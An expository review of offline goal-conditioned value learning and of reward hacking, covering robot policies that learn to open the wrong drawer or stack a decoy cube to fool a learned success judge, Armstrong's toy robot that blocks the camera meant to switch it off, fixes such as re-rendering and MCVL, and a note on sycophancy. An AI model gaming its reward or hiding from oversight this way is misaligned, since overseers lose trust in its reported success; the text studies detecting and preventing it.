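False shortcuts can also arise from the way a network generalises. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that several methods learned from short recordings of a four-legged robot in a large maze. GCIVL, the one-step method on which CGCIVL builds, gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. QRL's values followed the corridors instead.

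GCIVL and QRL differ in both network architecture and training objective, so Kang and colleagues swapped the networks to separate the two effects. GCIVL leaked much less with QRL's quasimetric network, while QRL failed to learn usable values with an ordinary network. They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its network architecture, not its training objective.

The first swap is good evidence for this, because only the network changed. The second is harder to interpret. QRL limits the length of each recorded move and relies on the triangle inequality to extend those limits to longer paths. An ordinary network need not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the objective can push distant states apart indefinitely. The ordinary network's failure shows that QRL's objective needs a constrained network, but it tells us little about what the objective contributes when it has one.

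The triangle inequality also turned out to be unnecessary for stopping the leak. Kang and colleagues propose a looser design, the Latent Alignment Network (LAN), which encodes the state and the goal separately:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖,

where φ_S and φ_G are learned encodings and the bars mean straight-line distance. Because a state can have a different encoding when it serves as a goal, LAN's values do not have to form a quasimetric. They still followed the corridors, as did those of a stricter network that uses one encoding for both and therefore gives the same distance in each direction. What these networks share is that they calculate a distance between learned encodings.

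LAN nevertheless keeps a weaker form of the triangle inequality. Let C(s, g) = −V(s, g) be the predicted cost of a journey. The ordinary rules of distance then give

C(s, g) ≤ C(s, w) + C(w, w) + C(w, g).

A triangle violation at a waypoint w therefore cannot exceed the network's predicted cost from w to itself. This cost should be zero, and training pushes it towards zero because a fifth of the goals are the current state. A tester who found only small self-costs could rule out large triangle violations without checking any triples.

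The same reasoning shows that LAN cannot represent one-way routes correctly. In the maze, getting from H to A takes 7 steps, but getting from A to H takes only one because of the hatch. The formula requires C(A, H) to be at most C(H, A) + C(A, A) + C(H, H), so with undiscounted costs the two self-costs must add up to at least 6. If training keeps both near zero, LAN must get the cost of at least one of the two journeys wrong, for example by underestimating the cost of getting from H to A.

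### Success in mazes and with robot arms

Kang and colleagues built LAN into a complete method, Latent-Aligned Value Learning (LAVL). Like HIQL, it has one policy that chooses subgoals and another that pursues them. It also penalises large changes in value across a recorded move to smooth out local errors. They tested it on 22 datasets from OGBench. In the cube tasks, a robot arm moves one, two or three cubes, and the scene task involves drawers, windows and locks. OTA, another method in the comparison, plans over groups of moves instead of single ones. The table shows average results.

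| Tasks | GCIVL | QRL | HIQL | CGCIVL | OTA | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mazes (6 datasets) | 32% | 75% | 45% | 68% | 73% | 91% |
| Ant mazes (6) | 25% | 42% | 69% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Humanoid mazes (6) | 7% | 8% | 45% | 45% | 82% | 83% |
| Cubes (3) | 30% | 2% | 8% | 12% | 5% | 45% |
| Scene (1) | 42% | 5% | 38% | 56% | 30% | 88% |

LAVL had the best or equal best result on 20 of the 22 datasets, and OTA beat it on the other two, both humanoid mazes. QRL did well in the point mazes but scored only 5, 1 and 0 per cent with one, two and three cubes. GCIVL with QRL's network did not have this drop in performance on the robot-arm tasks, so Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to QRL's objective.

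QRL can work with robot arms under other conditions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it learned to push and slide objects faster than competing methods, but those agents could gather new experience as they learned. The later failures occurred in offline training on different tasks, and neither paper isolates the cause.

LAVL and QRL differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of the constraint alone. A fairer comparison replaces only LAN and keeps the rest of LAVL. The table gives the best result for each network across three strengths of the smoothing penalty. MRN is the metric residual network of Liu and colleagues, and the last column is for the network that gives the same distance in both directions.

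| Task | LAN | IQE | MRN | Symmetric distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, giant | 91% | 45% | 29% | 46% |
| Ant maze, giant | 78% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Humanoid maze, giant | 80% | 80% | 75% | 83% |
| One cube | 79% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Scene | 87% | 26% | 31% | 14% |

In the ant and humanoid mazes, the constrained networks did about as well as LAN. They did much worse with the robot arm, but they also received less information about the current state. They pass both the state and the goal through a summary of only ten numbers, whereas LAN compresses only the goal. A one-cube state has 28 numbers, so the summary may have left out details needed to control the arm.

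Tests with a single policy avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues combined each of three networks with another one-step method and tried three settings for each. With one cube, the best results were 47 per cent for an ordinary network, 28 for IQE and 54 for LAN; with two cubes, they were 37, 40 and 51. LAN still did best, but IQE, the quasimetric network, trailed the ordinary network by less, and only with one cube.

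A later quasimetric method, Eik-HiQRL, adds a second policy for choosing subgoals and controls how quickly the predicted distance changes from place to place. When Kang and colleagues counted each method's best result during training, Eik-HiQRL matched LAVL at 99 per cent in a large point maze. It reached 12 per cent with one cube, against LAVL's 85, and 55 per cent on the scene task, against LAVL's 91. The scene result is far higher than QRL's 5 per cent, although QRL's figure is an average over the end of training.

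LAVL's smoothing penalty is a constraint, and its effect varied between tasks. At its highest strength, it raised success in the giant point maze from 28 to 91 per cent but lowered it in the giant humanoid maze from 80 to 57 per cent. The penalty does not suit one-way routes, because it assumes that a single move cannot greatly change the distance to a goal. When the agent leaves H through the hatch, its distance from H correctly jumps from 0 to 7. The penalty would push these two values closer together, which would help create the shortcut from A to H that the agent should avoid. The 22 datasets do not include the teleport mazes, so they provide little evidence of how LAVL would perform on random or one-way routes.

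### Why the same constraint can help or hinder

One reading of these results is that the constraint helps values generalise. A quasimetric network reduced GCIVL's leaks, improved its success in mazes, and nearly quadrupled Q-learning's score with the simulated car. The other reading is that the constraint hinders learning. Correct values obey the triangle inequality, but Wang and colleagues point out that methods such as Q-learning pass through many intermediate estimates that do not. Their combination of a quasimetric network with a standard actor-critic method was among the worst performers on robot-arm tasks.

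The maze shows how the constraint can both speed up learning and spread errors. After one round of Bellman updates, the agent has learned that F is one step from G and that G is one step from H, but it has not yet learned a route from F to H. A quasimetric network cannot represent those two distances without also putting H within two steps of F, which is correct and saves a round of training. But if the network holds a false distance of one step from A to H, the constraint also puts H within two steps of B. Because the constraint spreads each estimate to other pairs, its effect depends on whether the early estimates are accurate.

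Unsuitable intermediate values cannot explain QRL's failure with cubes, because QRL does not learn through a series of Bellman updates. The results therefore show two separate problems. A quasimetric network can interfere with one-step learning, and QRL's objective fails on some offline tasks for reasons that remain unclear.

### Higher success and fewer exploitable errors

An agent's success rate can change a great deal without any change in exploitation. CGCIVL's official success rate with one cube is 84 per cent, but it reached only 23 per cent when Kang and colleagues reran the method with a separate policy for choosing subgoals. They had already seen a single policy handle cubes better with GCIVL and HIQL. The drop may therefore reflect how the agent used its value estimates more than how accurate they were.

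Studies can also report very different results for the same method. Kang and colleagues found that QRL reached 86 per cent of goals in a large point maze, while Chowdhury and colleagues found that it reached 7 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues described goals by their coordinates alone, but this cannot explain the gap because a state in that maze consists of the same two coordinates. Differences in code or settings are more likely explanations.

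Kang and colleagues also measured value quality more directly, using what they call Kendall order consistency. They followed an expert's route to a goal and counted how often a later state on the route had a higher value than an earlier one. Correct values score 1 and random ones about 0.5. As the discount factor approached 1, ordinary networks' scores fell towards 0.5 in some mazes, while quasimetric networks scored higher and LAN scored highest. This is evidence that quasimetric networks and LAN learn more accurate values, though the researchers call the measure only a proxy because it ignores states away from the expert's route.

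A better score does not always mean that an exploitable error is gone. On the route from A to H, an unconstrained network with a single false shortcut from A to H scores 22/28, or 0.79. The constrained network that spread this error over three distances estimates that the eight squares on the route are 3.67, 4.67, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps from H, and scores 24/28, or 0.86. In both cases, an agent in B that is heading for H goes up to A and gets stuck.

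A direct test of exploitation would compare the predicted length of each attempt with its outcome. If an agent predicts 10 steps and never reaches the goal, it may well have followed a false shortcut. If it predicts 400 steps and fails, its distances could be accurate and its policy poor, or it may have learned little about the task. QRL's 5 per cent success rate with one cube is compatible with any of these explanations.

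## Experiments in which agents gamed the goal, in simulation and on robots

Benchmarks such as OGBench measure success using the simulator's record of where everything is, so an agent that passes a cube test has moved the cube. A physical robot has no such record, so designers increasingly use a learned model to detect success from camera images. An agent can then pass by producing images that the model wrongly classifies as success, and its values can still satisfy every structural constraint.

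### Early cases

The earlier example of a gripper that blocks the camera happened in simulation in 2017. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) cites another case from that year, in which the reward for stacking blocks depended on the height of a block's bottom face, so an agent could earn it by flipping the block over. Agents can also satisfy learned success classifiers without completing the task.

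*A toy model of the control problem* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a case simple enough to solve exactly. A robot on a small grid pushes blocks into a hole. Its designer wants one block in the hole, and a camera along the bottom row switches the robot off as soon as it detects one there. Because of noise, the robot receives its reward of 1 with probability 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two, and almost 1 for all six. Its best plan is to push a block in front of the camera, push the others into the hole unseen, and finish with the block that hid them. The extra blocks add less than 0.01 to the expected reward, so this plan is worthwhile only if the extra steps reduce it by less than that in total.

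Armstrong later programmed a smaller version and calculated the value of every action. In *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, a robot that looks 6 moves ahead pushes in one block and is then switched off. When it looks 17 moves ahead, it blocks the camera and pushes in two blocks, and when it looks 20 moves ahead, it pushes in all of them. At 45 moves ahead, every calculated value is correct, and the robot still blocks the camera.

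Small changes to the rules can remove the incentive to block the camera. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a neural network that learned a similar puzzle, though its programmers could not tell whether it had learned to block the camera. A commenter on Armstrong's animated version recalled an earlier demonstration, apparently this one, in which the best move was what the designers wanted. The robot can push the nearest block into the hole in three moves, and the puzzle then restarts with a new chance of reward, so repeating the intended solution probably earns the most reward.

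### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested what happens when a robot policy trains against a learned judge of success. Their main judge, Robometer, is a model that takes an instruction and eight frames of video and estimates the probability that the robot has carried out the instruction. The instruction and the model together specify the goal. Each policy learned a single task, so the policies were not goal-conditioned, but an agent that follows many instructions could train against the same judge.

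In the main task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the arm failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the researchers counted the attempt as a wrong-drawer failure. They measured this from the simulator's state, which Robometer does not receive. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations, and each training run then gave it 5,040 attempts with Robometer's final estimate as the reward. Control runs instead rewarded the policy for how far the middle drawer had opened, as measured by the simulator.

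| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training against Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, and both rose in all five runs. In the control runs, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, though the rise in failures could be chance. Because the initial policy, the training method and the number of attempts were the same in both, the difference must come from the reward. The same thing happened with RoboReward-8B, a reward model from *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026).

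These figures exclude attempts that opened both drawers, since those count as successes. The share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the control.

The policies then made 120 attempts per condition on a physical arm, with no further training. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training against Robometer, compared with 10.0 per cent for the control. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the control has a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction is well supported but the size is uncertain. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 attempts, compared with 3 to 5 for each control policy.

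The problem also appeared with the reward that *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends. This reward penalises each step and rewards estimated progress, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a large set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that this success test accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of real successes. It also accepted the wrong drawer sooner, so those attempts incurred fewer step penalties. Training on this reward raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 points.

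### Why accuracy and rising success hid the problem

Robometer separated successes from failures, and success rose during training. A designer would normally check for both before trusting a reward model.

A common measure of separation is AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. It was 0.914 when the failures were ordinary ones, but only 0.539 when they were wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is an average of these two, weighted by the 352 ordinary failures and 72 wrong-drawer failures:

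AUROC = (352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 = 0.850.

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would have been 0.759.

To find out what Robometer was missing, Luo and colleagues rescored videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, successes and wrong-drawer failures both averaged below 0.02. When it was to open the top drawer, videos in which the middle drawer opened averaged 0.747, against 0.602 for videos in which the top drawer opened. Robometer could distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another.

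As in the earlier gripper example, success rose because training replaced low-scoring failures with higher-scoring attempts, which included both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The researchers traced this in runs from another initial policy by repeating the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had been ordinary failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

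### Which outcomes training makes more common

A standard way to limit optimisation is to penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy π then maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the score of an attempt, π₀ is the initial policy, and KL measures how far the distribution of attempts has shifted. A large β means weak optimisation. The best solution multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of an outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, becomes

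P(c) = P₀(c) × E₀[e^(r/β) | c] / E₀[e^(r/β)],

where P₀ and E₀ refer to the initial policy. When optimisation is weak, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, which gives

P(c) ≈ P₀(c) × (1 + (E₀[r | c] − E₀[r]) / β).

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, even if real successes score higher still.

In the drawer task, successes scored an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. This implies that ordinary failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, stronger optimisation would have the following effect.

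| Strength of optimisation, 1/β | Success | Wrong drawer | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 4 | 42% | 31% | 27% |

Luo and colleagues made the same calculation with the actual scores, choosing β to match the increase in reward during training. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Across eight training runs, the average rises were 10.0 and 10.2. This supports the explanation, but nobody could have forecast the rises before training, because β came from the trained policies. The calculation also only reweights attempts the initial policy already makes, whereas training can produce new behaviour.

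Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages, so wrong-drawer failures replace successes as well if they score highest. This happened when the researchers restricted the policy to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing a different arm movement. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54, a change that a designer tracking success would have noticed.

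Comparing an outcome's score with the overall mean makes sense only if that outcome can replace any other. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube of nearly the same colour. The initial policy chose mainly by position, so it tended to pick from the same place even after the cubes had swapped places. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of those two outcomes.

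Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks, and they rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. When the target was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, and training eliminated decoy stacks, as predicted. The decoy scored well above the overall mean of about 0.33 in both arrangements, so a tester who compared it with that mean would have predicted an increase in both and been wrong about the second.

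### Checking and repairing a reward before training

A designer can use the rule as a test without a training run. The designer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels each outcome, scores each attempt with the reward model, and compares the wrong-object failures with the competing outcomes. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts for this, compared with 5,040 in one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the outcomes from video.

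If the test predicts a problem, the reward has to change. Weaker optimisation would only slow the problem, because wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the reward worse, because wrong-drawer failures then scored higher than successes.

The researchers' fix removes the credit an attempt earns by moving an object the instruction does not name. After each simulated attempt, they return those objects to their starting positions, render the video frames again, and give the new frames to Robometer. A stacked decoy goes back to the tabletop, so the new frames show an empty block. The accompanying table lists all nine full training studies, including two that use this re-rendered reward. The competing outcomes are all attempts in the drawer task and target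 stacks in the stacking task.

| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing outcomes | Predicted rise | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recommended reward | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, another initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17%, 20% |
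| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys together | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18%, 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20%, 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, and the researchers made seven of them before training, all except those for the two drawer studies that trained on Robometer's ordinary score. This is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would give, because the studies share three initial policies and all but one used some form of Robometer. The experiments with 24 noise patterns add some independent support. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

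The test predicts the direction of a change better than its size. With Robometer's ordinary score, wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points for the initial policy where the gap between the two means was 0.29, but by only 3.8 points for the one where the gap was 0.36.

It also requires someone to know what kind of failure to look for, and the initial policy must already produce that failure. If a policy blocked the camera in one attempt out of 1,000, there would be a 60 per cent chance of seeing no examples in 512 attempts. Training could still reinforce that behaviour until it became common.

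The re-rendered reward worked well in both tasks. In the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking task, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, policies trained with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Their success rates were about the same. Re-rendering the scene without moving the objects back did not help.

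A simpler rule gives no reward if any object not named in the goal moves more than a millimetre. It failed in the drawer task because the initial policy also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

Re-rendering requires a simulator during training and a list of objects that should not count. It leaves the robot where it was, so a gripper that blocked the camera would keep its score. It could also reject legitimate successes. For example, a robot told to fetch a cup may first have to move a box, and re-rendering the scene with the box back in place could make the result look impossible.

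Another fix combines Robometer with a second test, as in the earlier example with two cameras. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled, then multiplied its estimate by Robometer's. The combined score removed the rise in wrong-drawer failures and increased success more than Robometer alone did. But the classifier did just as well without Robometer, so the improvement came from the labelled examples.

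The full experiments cover two simulated tasks and one physical task. They show that a policy can pass both standard checks while learning the wrong behaviour, but they give little idea of how often this happens with other robots, instructions or reward models.

### False positives in general reward models

Liang and colleagues had already found a similar problem in RoboReward. They trained a physical arm against either RoboReward-4B or Robometer, starting from a policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. On the simpler of two tasks, success rose to 55 per cent with RoboReward and 85 per cent with Robometer. On the other, a two-stage task, it stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward and rose to 70 per cent with Robometer. The researchers attribute the gap on the simpler task to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object. That score ended the attempt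 early and reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large.

Robometer's better result here is compatible with its failure in the drawer task, because a reward model can accept fewer wrong objects than its predecessor and still accept enough for an agent to exploit during training.

Robometer's training data may explain what it missed. The model learns to estimate progress and to choose which of two videos better follows an instruction. In some pairs, the videos show different tasks, and the video of the wrong task gets a progress score of zero. If the tasks in most pairs differ in obvious ways, the model can learn to recognise an action without learning which object the instruction names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action applied to another object in the same scene.

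More negative examples may not be enough. Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created some by keeping a successful video and changing its instruction, sometimes to one the video almost satisfied. They describe this as the reverse of hindsight relabelling, because it turns successes into failures. RoboReward-8B was trained on such examples and still rewarded the wrong drawer.

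Another result from Lee and colleagues seems to favour the ordinary accuracy check. They trained policies in three simulated tasks against reward models of varying quality, and a model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the policy's eventual success. This is consistent with the drawer results, in which success also rose. They measured accuracy as the average error on a five-point scale. If a reward model were perfect except that it gave every wrong-drawer failure 5 points instead of 1, its average error on the initial drawer policy would be only 0.56 points.

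Results on the larger benchmark give less reason for confidence. None of the 22 models tested on its 2,831 episodes from physical robots did well across all the tasks. A physical robot trained with rewards from RoboReward-8B did better than one trained with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model, but not as well as one trained with rewards from people.

### Filtering experience during training

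Instead of repairing the reward, a designer can control which experiences the agent learns from. Opryshko and colleagues propose a method for this called Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL). The agent learns a model of its reward alongside its value function. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then estimates the return of each copy over n steps:

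R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(n−1) R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γ^n Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward model and Q is the value function, both frozen as they were before the new experience. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other.

In one grid task, the agent has to move a box upwards. It first learns in a safe version, then enters a version where one cell gives a false bonus of 5 and collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent trained on the bonus returns to collect it again. The frozen reward model does not count the bonus, so this copy scores lower than the one trained without it, and MCVL discards the experience.

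In tests on four grid tasks and three simulated robot-control tasks, with 10 runs of each, ordinary learners gamed the reward, while MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

These results depend on the agent starting with sound values. In the grid tasks, the agent first trained in a version where gaming was impossible. In the robot tasks, it began with random movements that were unlikely to trigger the false rewards. Without initial training, MCVL did no better than an ordinary learner. In a task where standing on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only with a model that tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

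The initial data may account for much of the benefit. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and accepted every later experience, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter made a clear difference in a task where a supervisor is sometimes absent, because without it 9 of the 10 runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In one run with a simulated ant, the policy exploited errors in the frozen reward model, and its predicted return rose above the achievable maximum while its true performance collapsed.

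MCVL also guarantees that accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most twice the largest error in the estimated returns. Wentworth's objection to such bounds applies too, because the initial data do not cover policies that have learned to exploit a flaw.

MCVL would probably not have prevented the wrong-drawer failures. Robometer scored them nearly as high as successes from the start, so a reward model trained on those scores would have scored them highly too. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts instead of following the track. If the reward model has already learned to assign high rewards to boosts, the filter will accept experiences that lead to more of them.

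### Language-model agents

Training can strengthen unwanted behaviour in language models in the same way. Luo and colleagues note that Shapira and colleagues used the same formula in 2026 to explain why training on human preferences can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Language-model agents usually have no goal-conditioned value function, so a tester has no table of distances to check for violations. The tester can still run the test before training, which needs only a sample of the model's outputs, their scores, and someone who can recognise the unwanted behaviour.
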